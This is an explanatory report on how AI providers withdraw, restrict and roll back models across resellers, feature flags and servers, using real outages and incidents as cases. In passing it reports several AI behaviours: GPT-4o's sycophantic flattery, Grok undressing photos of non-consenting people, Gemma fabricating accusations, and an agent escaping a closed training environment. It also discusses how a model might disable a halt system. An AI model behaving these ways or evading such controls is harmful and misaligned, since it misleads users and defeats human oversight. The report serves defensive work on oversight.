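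Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologized on June 10, the day after launch. Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would switch openly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for a refusal.

Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that users can probe a visible one to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. In an emergency, any provider would be tempted to hide a safeguard for the same reasons. But people who don't know that a safeguard has affected them can't report a mistake, so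 the provider loses its best source of information about collateral loss. They may also build on deliberately poor work. For example, a programmer may put subtly bad code into use, when an open refusal would have let them go elsewhere.

Another complaint, about notice in automated work, was more accurate. Agents' Last Exam reports that when a task moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 midway, the system recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the response. The app shows users a message about the switch, but a program that reads only the response would treat Opus 4.8's work as Fable 5's.

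## Restricting apps, programming interfaces and cloud resellers

A restriction affects only the requests that pass through the system enforcing it, and people can reach a popular model in many ways. Fable 5 launched in Anthropic's apps and API, in two Amazon services, on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and inside products that other firms had built on it. If a provider misses one of these routes, the people it wants to stop can use that one instead.

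### Who controls each route

| Route | Who can switch it off | Who knows the end user | How an instruction travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | The developer | Inside one company |
| Developer's API | The developer | The customer holding the key | Inside one company; the customer's program gets an error |
| Coding tool from another firm | The toolmaker or the developer | The toolmaker and the user's employer | Developer to toolmaker |
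| Cloud reseller | The reseller, at the developer's request | The reseller's customer | Developer to reseller, then to each of its regions |
| Another firm's product | That firm or any of its suppliers | That firm | From company to company along the supply chain |
| Copy on a customer's isolated network | The customer | The customer | A message the customer can ignore |
| Published weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | No channel exists |

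Some requests pass through several companies before they reach a model. Microsoft offered Fable 5 in Foundry, its Azure service for running AI models, and said the model also powered agents in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. GitHub (2026) listed ten places where programmers could select Fable 5 in Copilot, including Apple's Xcode and a phone app. In companies, an administrator had to turn the model on first. When a bank's programmer asks Copilot a question in Xcode, the bank, GitHub, Microsoft and Anthropic may each be able to stop the request.

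Any one of the parties that control a route to a model can close it, but withdrawing the model completely requires closing every route. Suppose 80% of users reach a model through the developer's own app and API, and 20% through resellers. The developer shuts off access in ten minutes, but the resellers take four hours. In between, leakage (the share of users who still have access) is 20%. If a tenth of the blocked users also have a cloud account and switch to it, leakage rises to 28%. Attackers are more likely than most users to look for another route.

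The company that runs the machines may not be the one responsible for the service. On Foundry, Claude runs in Azure, but Anthropic processes the customer's data and guarantees the level of service (Virtualization Review, 2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Claude through Bedrock, which normally keeps customers' data within AWS, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which gives customers Anthropic's own platform (AWS, 2026). A restriction on "Amazon customers" would have to cover both services.

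### What resellers know and what they must do

End-user codes, which let a provider block one person instead of a whole business customer, can also pass through resellers. Vercel's gateway forwards requests to models from many developers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), customers can attach an anonymous code to each request, and Vercel passes it to Anthropic even when Amazon or Google is running the model. Google introduced a similar label for its own Gemini models on November 11, 2026, partly for resellers, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

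These codes are optional, and each app creates its own, so a person blocked in one app may look like a new user in another.

Resellers also have to keep more records for the most capable models. Google Cloud stores every prompt to Fable and Mythos models and every answer for up to 30 days, whereas for ordinary models it may log prompts only after a classifier flags something suspicious. Customers must agree to share the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. AWS has a similar rule and warns that the shared data leaves AWS's security boundary. Anthropic wants the records because some kinds of misuse are visible only across many exchanges.

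These records let the developer find misuse by people it doesn't serve directly, but responding to it may take time. Google's staff may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation, and Google can suspend access if the customer fails to fix the problem or the abuse is severe. A company whose chatbot has one abusive user would probably prefer this process to immediate suspension. In an emergency, the developer and reseller would need a quicker procedure.

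Gateways can also complicate restrictions by automatically sending refused requests to other models. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) advised Vercel's customers to list fallback models, which the gateway tries in order if Anthropic refuses a request to Fable 5. This lets harmless work continue when Anthropic refuses a request by mistake. But if the list includes another developer's model with weaker safeguards, that model may answer a request that Anthropic meant to block.

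### How resellers carried out the June suspension

At 9:26pm Eastern time on June 12, about four hours after Anthropic received the government's order, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". This is according to a copy on Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Based on the wording, Anthropic appears to have relied on AWS to switch the models off in Bedrock.

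The four-hour gap doesn't measure AWS's speed, because the notice doesn't give the time when Anthropic made its request or when the last customer lost access. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice and also lists it under Northern Virginia. Bedrock had also launched Fable 5 in Stockholm, so a customer who followed only that region's status might have missed the notice.

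GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day, citing Anthropic's public announcement, and kept the other Claude models running. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), sessions in progress began to fail. Google Cloud's release notes list the model's June 9 launch but not its suspension or return, so a customer could not have learned from them why the model had stopped working.

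The instruction to shut down fully was easy to pass on because it applied to everyone. Excluding only foreign nationals would have required help from AWS's customers. Greenberg Traurig advised both developers and customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

Some cloud customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, the day Anthropic restored the model in its own products. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, reports that Bedrock's US route already worked in a test at 2:50am Eastern time that day.

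Other Bedrock routes failed. The "Global" route, which can send a request to data centres around the world, returned a server error from Virginia and a data-retention error from Tokyo. A separate endpoint called Mantle returned an error in five regions indicating that the model did not exist. AWS had published sample code for both at launch, so customers who had copied it might have thought that Fable 5 was still suspended. Classmethod could not identify the causes and had not tested Mantle before the suspension, so the suspension may not have caused the faults.

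AWS's list showed Fable 5 as active in all five regions during these failures. To confirm that access has been restored or revoked, a company should therefore send a test request through every route instead of relying on the model's listed status.

Vercel's gateway also had Fable 5 back on July 1, and so did Copilot, according to a copy of GitHub's announcement on traeai (2026). Foundry may have had it by then too, since Microsoft had linked its copy to Copilot. The date for Google Cloud is less clear because its release notes don't mention the return.

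### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, users were asking it to undress people in photographs, mostly women but also some children. They could do this on the social network X by replying publicly to the Grok account or using an edit button on a picture. Grok also had a separate app and website.

On January 9, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot reported that even on X, the limit stopped only free users who replied publicly to the Grok account, while others could edit pictures on the desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in X's app.

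One argument for the paywall was that the company has subscribers' card details on file, so it could in theory identify anyone who misused the feature (Fortune, 2026). That might deter some people, but abusers who pay keep access and can still make the images.

X announced broader measures on January 14, DW reported. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, including the United Kingdom, but only "via the Grok account and in Grok in X".

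The following afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with X's edit button. It also noted that X's statement didn't mention the separate Grok site. PBS News reported that the separate Grok Imagine app was still generating explicit images.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and the United Kingdom tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. On January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts, so xAI could have blocked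 far more of them.

Meanwhile, Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such images in large numbers. A regulator that looked only at public posts would have seen a big improvement, even though the chatbot still complied with most of the reporters' requests. Ofcom, the British regulator, called X's changes "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. AP's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after the changes. The European Commission was more cautious and opened an investigation on January 26.

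A reporter at The Verge later got Grok to undress pictures of himself in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website didn't require an account. Without accounts, a provider can't limit a function to subscribers, and someone it has banned can return.

Musk's companies ran both X and the separate app, so they could act without waiting for an outside reseller. They may have overlooked some endpoints or deliberately left them open, and they did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Restricting buttons and public replies one at a time was a poor method because the harm is the same wherever the picture is made. A classifier placed next to the image model would check requests from every endpoint, including any the companies had overlooked.

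### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

Restricting a single endpoint makes more sense when the harm depends on who uses the model. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and also offered them in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated a false accusation against her, with links to news articles that didn't exist, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*.

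Google announced around November 1 that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. It said that people who weren't developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use Google had never intended. AI Studio required users to declare that they were developers, but that evidently hadn't kept everyone else out. VentureBeat reported that developers could still use Gemma through the API.

Closing the website was a proportionate response if Google's aim was to stop the public from treating an experimental model as a reference work. It spared developers who had built programs on the API. But Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that Blackburn accused the model of defamation. Closing the website did little to address that, because the same model could still generate the same false claim for users of any app built on it.

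### Copies on military networks

In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the data company Palantir and cleared for information up to the "secret" level, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon later demanded that AI companies allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to some uses in autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

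The government suggested that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, denied this in a court filing in March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never been able to make Claude stop working, change how it functions or shut off the military's access, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In April the company told an appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The argument concerned classified networks, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

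This argument served Anthropic's interests, but it is technically plausible. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the company can't send them an instruction the way it can change a setting on its own servers. The company could refuse to supply the next version, but the installed copy would keep working. A supplier could in principle hide a shutdown mechanism in a model before delivery. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Testing reduces that risk but probably can't eliminate it.

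A military customer has good reasons to reject a remote switch. If officers rely on a model to plan an evacuation and lose it halfway through, people could die, and an enemy who gained control of the switch could use it at the worst moment. After the June order, a foreign military using a US model would also have to consider that Washington could have it switched off.

The public also has an interest in someone being able to stop the model. Researchers might discover after delivery that it gives dangerously wrong advice in certain situations, or officials might use it to spy on people illegally. If only the users can switch it off, they may leave it running because they have little reason to stop it.

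The best compromise is probably a switch inside the military's network, controlled by an official who doesn't command the people using the model. The developer could report a defect to that official but couldn't shut anything down itself. This arrangement would address the fear of sabotage by the supplier while still letting someone other than the users intervene. But the official would work for the same government, so the switch would be a weak safeguard if the government's leaders ordered the misuse.

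### Published weights

Although a developer can't recall published weights, companies that host the models can withdraw their own copies. In July 2026, Google Cloud announced it would retire its hosted versions of 16 open models on October 21, including models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. This was a routine retirement with three months' notice, and customers could keep using the models on their own machines or through another host.

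A government that wanted to restrict an open model in an emergency would have to instruct every company hosting it, in every country, and foreign companies might refuse.

Withdrawing hosted copies would still restrict access to the largest models, which require several expensive processors. A student who pays a few cents per question usually can't afford such hardware, but a government or a well-funded criminal group can. Withdrawal would restrict access to small models even less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the models Google was retiring, runs on a well-equipped home computer.

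## Feature flags and the time a change takes to reach every server

Even on the routes a provider controls, a restriction takes effect only when the servers start applying it. A popular model may run on thousands of servers in several regions. Installing new software on all of them could take hours, so engineers install the code for a restriction in advance and switch it on with a feature flag.

Software companies often use flags to release new functions gradually. Google, for example, turns a function on region by region and project by project, starting with its own internal projects, to catch faults before they reach most customers, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Engineers can withdraw a function by changing its flag back.

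### From a written rule to a refused request

Suppose attackers in two countries, A and B, are using a model's code-execution tool to break into hospitals. The provider decides to withdraw the tool in those countries from everyone except vetted security professionals. An engineer writes this rule:

```
rule 412:
  if   user.group        is not  "vetted_defenders"
  and  request.country   is in   ["A", "B"]
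  and  request.tool      is      "code_execution"
  and  request.endpoint  is not  "internal_testing"
  then refuse, reason = "rule 412"
  else continue
```

The rule blocks a request only if all four conditions are true. A student in country A loses the tool but can still chat with the model. A vetted defender there keeps both, and nothing changes for anyone in country C.

If an account has no recorded group, the first condition is true, so the rule can refuse its requests. If the address lookup finds no country, the second condition is false and the request gets through. The engineer may not have intended either result, so they should specify in the rule what happens when information is missing.

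The endpoint condition applies to every product except the one it names, so it also covers products the engineer has forgotten and products the company launches later. A list of products to restrict would have left those products unrestricted, as seems to have happened with some of the ways to reach Grok's image editor.

Next, a program checks the rule. It can confirm that the country codes exist, no field is blank and the rule isn't unusually large. It can also apply the rule to a record of the past hour's traffic and count the users who would have been refused. If the engineer expected about 3,000 and the count is 4 million, someone has probably typed "or" instead of "and". The checks take a minute or two, and a second engineer can use the count to decide whether to approve the rule.

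The flag system stores the approved rule in a central database under a new version number and distributes it to the servers. Each server keeps a copy of the rules in its own memory, called a cache, because querying the database for every request would be slow. When a request arrives, the server gets the user's group from the account, the country from the address lookup, and the tool and endpoint from the request, then evaluates the rule.

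Some servers also cache the result. If they decide at 14:00 that a customer may use the tool, they reuse that decision for the next minute. Caching saves almost no work for a rule this simple, and the customer may keep access for an extra minute after a restriction. A server should therefore discard its cached decisions whenever a new rule arrives.

### Pushing changes and polling for them

One of the two common ways to distribute a rule is polling, in which each server checks the flag system for changes at regular intervals. If the interval is 30 seconds, a server receives a new rule after 15 seconds on average. But a restriction isn't complete until the last server has it, and if 2,000 servers check at random moments, the last one will almost always take nearly the full 30 seconds. Polling every second would shorten the delay, but the flag system would have to handle 2,000 requests a second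 instead of about 67, and nearly all of them would return no change.

When a flag system pushes changes, it keeps a connection open to every server and sends each change as soon as someone approves it. The change might arrive within a second, but a server can't always distinguish a broken connection from an idle one. A server that loses its connection at 13:50 may never receive a restriction sent at 14:00, and it will keep accepting requests the restriction should have blocked.

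It makes sense to combine the two methods, pushing changes for speed and polling about every 30 seconds to catch missed messages. Each server should also report which version of the rules it is applying. The provider then knows when the last server has changed over, and can have the router stop sending requests to any server that hasn't reported.

A server's report that it has the rule doesn't show that users have lost access. InfoQ's *Building Reliability into the Cloud* recommends "confirmation loops" for the related task of moving traffic away from a failing region. In these loops, the system checks that the change had the intended effect. Test requests sent through every route can check a restriction in the same way, provided that they include some requests the new rule should still allow.

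### When a server cannot reach the flag system

A server that loses contact with the flag system can keep applying its last copy of the rules, allow everything or refuse everything.

Keeping the last copy of the flags works well most of the time, because most failures happen when no urgent change is under way. But a server that loses contact just before the provider issues a restriction will let the attackers in for as long as the failure lasts. Allowing everything is worse for safety, since the server also drops the restrictions it already had, but it suits checks where mistakes do little harm, such as usage limits. Refusing everything keeps attackers out but turns any fault in the flag system into a full shutdown.

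For a safety restriction, the best choice is probably for a server that can't get updates to keep using its last copy of the rules for a short, fixed time and then refuse only the dangerous functions. Suppose each copy expires after five minutes unless the server renews it, and each renewal brings the newest rules. A server that can't renew its copy in time stops offering code execution but continues ordinary chat. Five minutes after the provider restricts code execution, every server, including any the provider can't contact, will therefore have either received the restriction or stopped offering the tool.

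The drawback is that a long fault in the flag system takes the tool away from everyone, including the vetted defenders. If the fault lasts 40 minutes, they lose it for at least 35. The provider could allow a longer expiry time for less dangerous functions. A server that has just started and has no copy of the rules should refuse the dangerous functions until it gets one.

### Answers and agents already at work

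A new rule doesn't automatically affect work that a server has already accepted. During a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, whose servers screen requests to Anthropic's interface, most people trying to log in through Cloudflare's Access product failed, but those already logged in were unaffected. BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that Google's June 2025 outage similarly did not directly affect streaming and computing resources that customers were already using. This helps customers during an accidental outage, but during a revocation it may let the people the provider wants to stop continue their work.

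Ordinary answers are easy to handle because the server can stop them partway through. Getting half an answer is annoying but rarely does much damage, and most answers would have finished within a minute or two anyway.

Agents are harder to stop safely because they change things as they work. Suppose an agent updating a shop's website has deleted the old price list but not yet uploaded the new one. Stopping it immediately would leave the website without prices. The website will still work if the provider instead lets the agent finish its current step and refuses the next. But a step can be a program that runs for an hour, so this method needs a time limit.

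The provider can also save the agent's state before stopping it, so that a person or a fallback model can continue the work. Ordinary software can save the files and the log of completed steps without using the model, whereas asking the agent to write a handover note would keep the model running longer while the provider is trying to withdraw it.

The best method depends on why the provider is restricting access. If the agent may be hacking a hospital, the provider should stop it at once and accept the risk of a half-finished step. If a customer has lost access because of a regional rule or a legal order, nobody suspects the agent of doing harm, so it is usually worth giving it a minute to finish its step and save its work. An order that takes effect immediately may not allow even that minute unless it includes an exception.

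Stopping the model doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. The provider can shut down any that run on its own machines, but programs on a customer's computer may continue until the customer notices.

### A worst case of 21 minutes and 30 seconds

Suppose a provider's servers poll every 30 seconds and cache decisions for 60 seconds. Agents may work for up to 20 minutes, and the servers check permission only when an agent starts. The provider issues a restriction at 14:00:00.

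In the worst case, a server polls just before the change, so it doesn't receive the restriction until 14:00:30. Moments before that, it approves a customer under the old rule and caches the approval until 14:01:30. The customer starts an agent just before that approval expires, and the agent runs until 14:21:30.

30 seconds + 60 seconds + 20 minutes = 21 minutes 30 seconds

The agent accounts for 93% of the delay. The table shows how other designs would change the result, assuming no step takes longer than 40 seconds.

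| Design | Rule arrives | Cached decision | Work in progress | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 s | 60 s | 20 min | 21 min 30 s |
| Poll every 5 seconds | 5 s | 60 s | 20 min | 21 min 5 s |
| Poll every 30 seconds, check before every step | 30 s | 60 s | 40 s | 2 min 10 s |
| Push, clear the cache, check before every step | 1 s | 0 s | 40 s | 41 s |
| Push, clear the cache, stop at once | 1 s | 0 s | 0 s | 1 s |

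Polling six times as often saves only 25 seconds, whereas checking before every step saves more than 19 minutes. These totals assume that every server can reach the flag system. If a server can't, the five-minute expiry time described above replaces the 30 seconds or 1 second in the second column. Long-lived login tokens can add further delay if the servers rely on them to decide what a user may do.

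### Google Cloud, June 2025

Systems that distribute rules quickly can also spread mistakes quickly. Google Cloud's Service Control system checks customers' requests against usage limits and other policies. It runs separately in each region, but Google copies the policies between regions almost instantly.

Google added a new kind of check on May 29, 2025, according to its incident report, which Ventrata, a customer, reproduced on its own status page. Google released the code region by region as a precaution, but the check ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared. None appeared during the release, so the release did not test the check. Engineers had included a "red-button" to turn the check off, but they had not put the check behind a feature flag or written code to handle missing data.

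At about 10:45am Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the policy reached every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted and crashed again. Customers around the world got errors from 10:49am to 1:49pm, according to thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates*, which summarises Google's preliminary report. Engineers bypassed the faulty check and restored most regions within two hours. One US region took longer because its database was overloaded.

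Some products recovered even later. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists a duration of 7 hours and 27 minutes. The first status update it records came at 11:46am, about an hour after the bad policy entered the system.

Google said that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in testing. That supports putting every new check behind a flag and testing it with the data that triggers it. An AI company should therefore not use a type of restriction for the first time in an emergency. It could create a test account in every region and regularly restrict each account by user, country, tool and endpoint. If one of these rules crashed a server, engineers would find out during a planned test.

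### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's outage began with a file its own systems had generated. The company scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and the scoring program reads a file listing the features it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so it can respond quickly when attackers change tactics.

At 11:05 UTC on November 18, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the file began to return duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The scoring program, which normally used about 60 features, failed when the new file exceeded its limit of 200. Cloudflare (2025) gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the time errors began.

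An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers misread it for a long time. They were updating the database gradually, so some of the five-minute rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. Engineers stopped sending out new files at 14:24, tested an old one and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. The engineers needed about two hours to identify the file as the cause and another 45 minutes or so to prepare an older version, but only about six minutes to send it to the whole network.

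Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one returned errors, while the older one kept working but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people. On a classifier where zero means "harmless", the same default would let every dangerous request through. A provider should therefore record a missing score as missing, not as a number, and let the rule that uses the score decide what to do.

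After the outage, Cloudflare said it would check files from its own systems as strictly as it checks what users send. A server should also keep its last working file until it has loaded the new one. In this outage, bot scores would then have been slightly out of date, but traffic would have kept flowing. Cloudflare also plans more "global kill switches for features", so that engineers can turn off one faulty part without stopping the rest.

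Most Cloudflare customers could not log in to its dashboard during parts of the outage because the login page used another Cloudflare product that was failing. A customer who needed to block an attacker then might have been unable to. Cloudflare also reports that changes to Access settings failed or spread very slowly until it began repairing Access at 13:05.

### OpenAI, December 2024

Engineers can also lose access to the controls they need to undo a change. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of computers managed by software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which manages the machines, and a data plane, where the machines do work such as running models.

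On December 11, 2024, between 2:51pm and 3:20pm Pacific time, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on all its clusters. Every machine then started sending requests to its cluster's control plane. These requests took more work to handle in larger clusters, and they overwhelmed the control plane in most of the largest ones. OpenAI had tested the service the day before on a smaller cluster, where it caused no trouble.

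The models could have kept running without the control plane for a while, but OpenAI's services depended on it to look up one another's addresses. Each machine had cached the addresses it used, and these copies expired over about 20 minutes. During that time everything seemed to work, so the installation continued.

Engineers received alerts at 3:13pm and had found the cause by 3:16pm, when the first customers noticed problems. They needed to remove the monitoring service, but could only do so through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control plane and giving it more computing power, all at once. The first cluster recovered at 4:36pm, 80 minutes after they found the cause. ChatGPT was mostly back at 5:45pm, and the last services recovered at 7:38pm, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

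This case supports keeping the controls separate from the service they control. OpenAI promised "break-glass" access, an emergency way in that works even when the normal one is overloaded. In a revocation system, the off switch would not share a login page, network or address lookup with the model. Otherwise an attack that floods the service could also stop engineers from restricting it. Separate access needs strong protection, because anyone who obtains it can switch the model off.

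The 20-minute cache also suggests that a change that looks harmless after five minutes may still be failing. Before concluding that a change has worked, engineers should either wait for the longest cache to expire or clear the caches on a few machines and check the results.

OpenAI had a shorter outage, of about 30 minutes, after a safety mechanism paused some changes to how much computing power each model got. Automatic systems kept adding changes to a queue, and when the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and removed several copies of the models from service, OpenAI reported. A flag system that reconnects after a failure should therefore skip the changes it missed and apply only the newest complete set of rules.

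### Acting fast without breaking everything

Google and Cloudflare both sent faulty data to their whole networks within minutes, which is a reason to introduce changes slowly. But if a safety restriction spread region by region over a day, attackers could use that time to move to a region it hadn't reached.

Tested and new rules should roll out at different speeds. A restriction that the provider has already tested in every region should take effect everywhere at once. A newly written rule should first go to a small group of servers. If 20 of 2,000 servers try it for 60 seconds, a rule that crashes them briefly interrupts service for about 1% of users, while a rule that works reaches the other servers one minute later. When a minute is too long to wait, the provider can turn on a broader restriction that it has already tested, such as disabling the tool for everyone in the two countries,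 and replace it with the narrower rule once that rule passes its test.

A one-minute trial won't catch every fault. It would probably have caught Google's crashes, which began almost as soon as the bad policy arrived, but not OpenAI's, because caching hid them for longer and they occurred only on large clusters.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a system that tracks the jobs running models on its research computers and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

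凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job that is using a model. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached, and OpenAI wants to reduce the delay until jobs stop instantly. The system covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others.

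If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until Control Room works again. This is a sensible choice for research, where a false alarm wastes expensive computer time but doesn't cut off any customers. It also stops a model from escaping control by disabling the system. If all of ChatGPT worked this way, one fault in the control system could shut out every user.

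日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports the 35-second stop as a measure for research jobs, so it shouldn't be read as the time OpenAI would need to withdraw a model from the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, treats research, internal use and public release separately. According to 凤凰网, services for customers run on a more centralised system with its own means of taking models down. That might make them easier to stop, but a public withdrawal also has to reach resellers and other companies' products.

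Even for research jobs, the halt is a small part of the total delay. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported on an agent that had reached the internet from a closed training environment, before OpenAI announced Control Room. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a target for the company's monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were expected to pause the job.

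If both steps take the full time, the job runs for an hour before anyone orders a halt, and the 35-second delay adds about 1%. Removing the cache would save at most those 35 seconds. Control Room also lets the monitoring system pause a job by itself when the risk is high enough, which could save up to half an hour.

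## Rolling back to an earlier model and restoring access

When a provider withdraws a model, the previous version usually takes over its users' requests, but the provider may have stopped running that version weeks earlier. Rolling back is easiest just after a release, while the old version still handles most of the traffic, and a gradual release prolongs that period.

### Testing a new version on a few users

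In a gradual release, engineers send a small share of traffic, called the canary, to the new version. They compare the new version's performance on this traffic with the old version's performance on the rest, then expand the new version if it does as well and withdraw it if it does worse. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is 1%. Engineers could easily overlook such a small rise, so they have to count errors separately for each version.

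Google recommends monitoring error codes and response times for a simple web service. These measures are less useful for an AI model, because it can return bad advice quickly and with a success code. Anthropic tried its changes on canary groups before the faults of August 2025, but its tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Changes in tone or judgement also take longer to detect. *Canary Release* notes that a canary release should finish in minutes or hours, while a statistical comparison of how users respond to two versions can take days.

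### Why an emergency restriction can't start with 5% of users

Starting small protects most users from a faulty change, but a restriction applied to only 5% of users would leave most attackers with access.

Cloudflare had a second outage on December 5, 2025, while hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It sent a configuration change to its whole network at once, which broke 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback.

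*Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, recommends handling both gradual and emergency changes with one system that can distribute changes as fast as anyone might need, with separate limits on its speed. In an emergency, engineers raise the limits and keep using the system they know. The limits also have to be hard to bypass by accident. After one incident, Google Cloud admitted that a change had spread too fast because its systems had not enforced the safety checks in its gradual rollout process.

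A provider that regularly tests its restrictions should also test its rollback setting, such as "send all requests for the new model to the old one", on a small share of real traffic.

In Google's June 2025 outage, engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, according to BTW Media, but the "red-button" was not ready until about 25 minutes in and did not reach every region until about 40. Three-quarters of that time came after the diagnosis. Rehearsals can reveal such problems. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because engineers had never tested their rollback procedures, which turned out to be flawed.

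Even a tested emergency measure may be too drastic for a small problem. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 2016 YouTube outage in which a risky attempt to reduce load set off further failures. They advise accepting riskier fixes only for more severe incidents. By that standard, moving every user to a model that hasn't run for months would be a poor response to a fault in one tool.

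### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

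OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A longer trial with the same measures might not have helped, because people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the update, which probably made the problem worse.

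By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a temporary fix. According to *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025), the original prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions.

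New instructions couldn't undo the training, so OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. All free users had it by Tuesday, and the company expected to finish with paying users later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI has not explained why free users came first. Cloudflare also releases software to free customers first, and OpenAI may have had a similar reason, since a rollback can go wrong like any other change.

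The rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI says was to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The first users to get the update had it for roughly five days, so an instant rollback would have shortened their exposure by only about a day. The change of instructions reached users sooner, but OpenAI published no figures on how much it helped.

### What the old model needs in order to run

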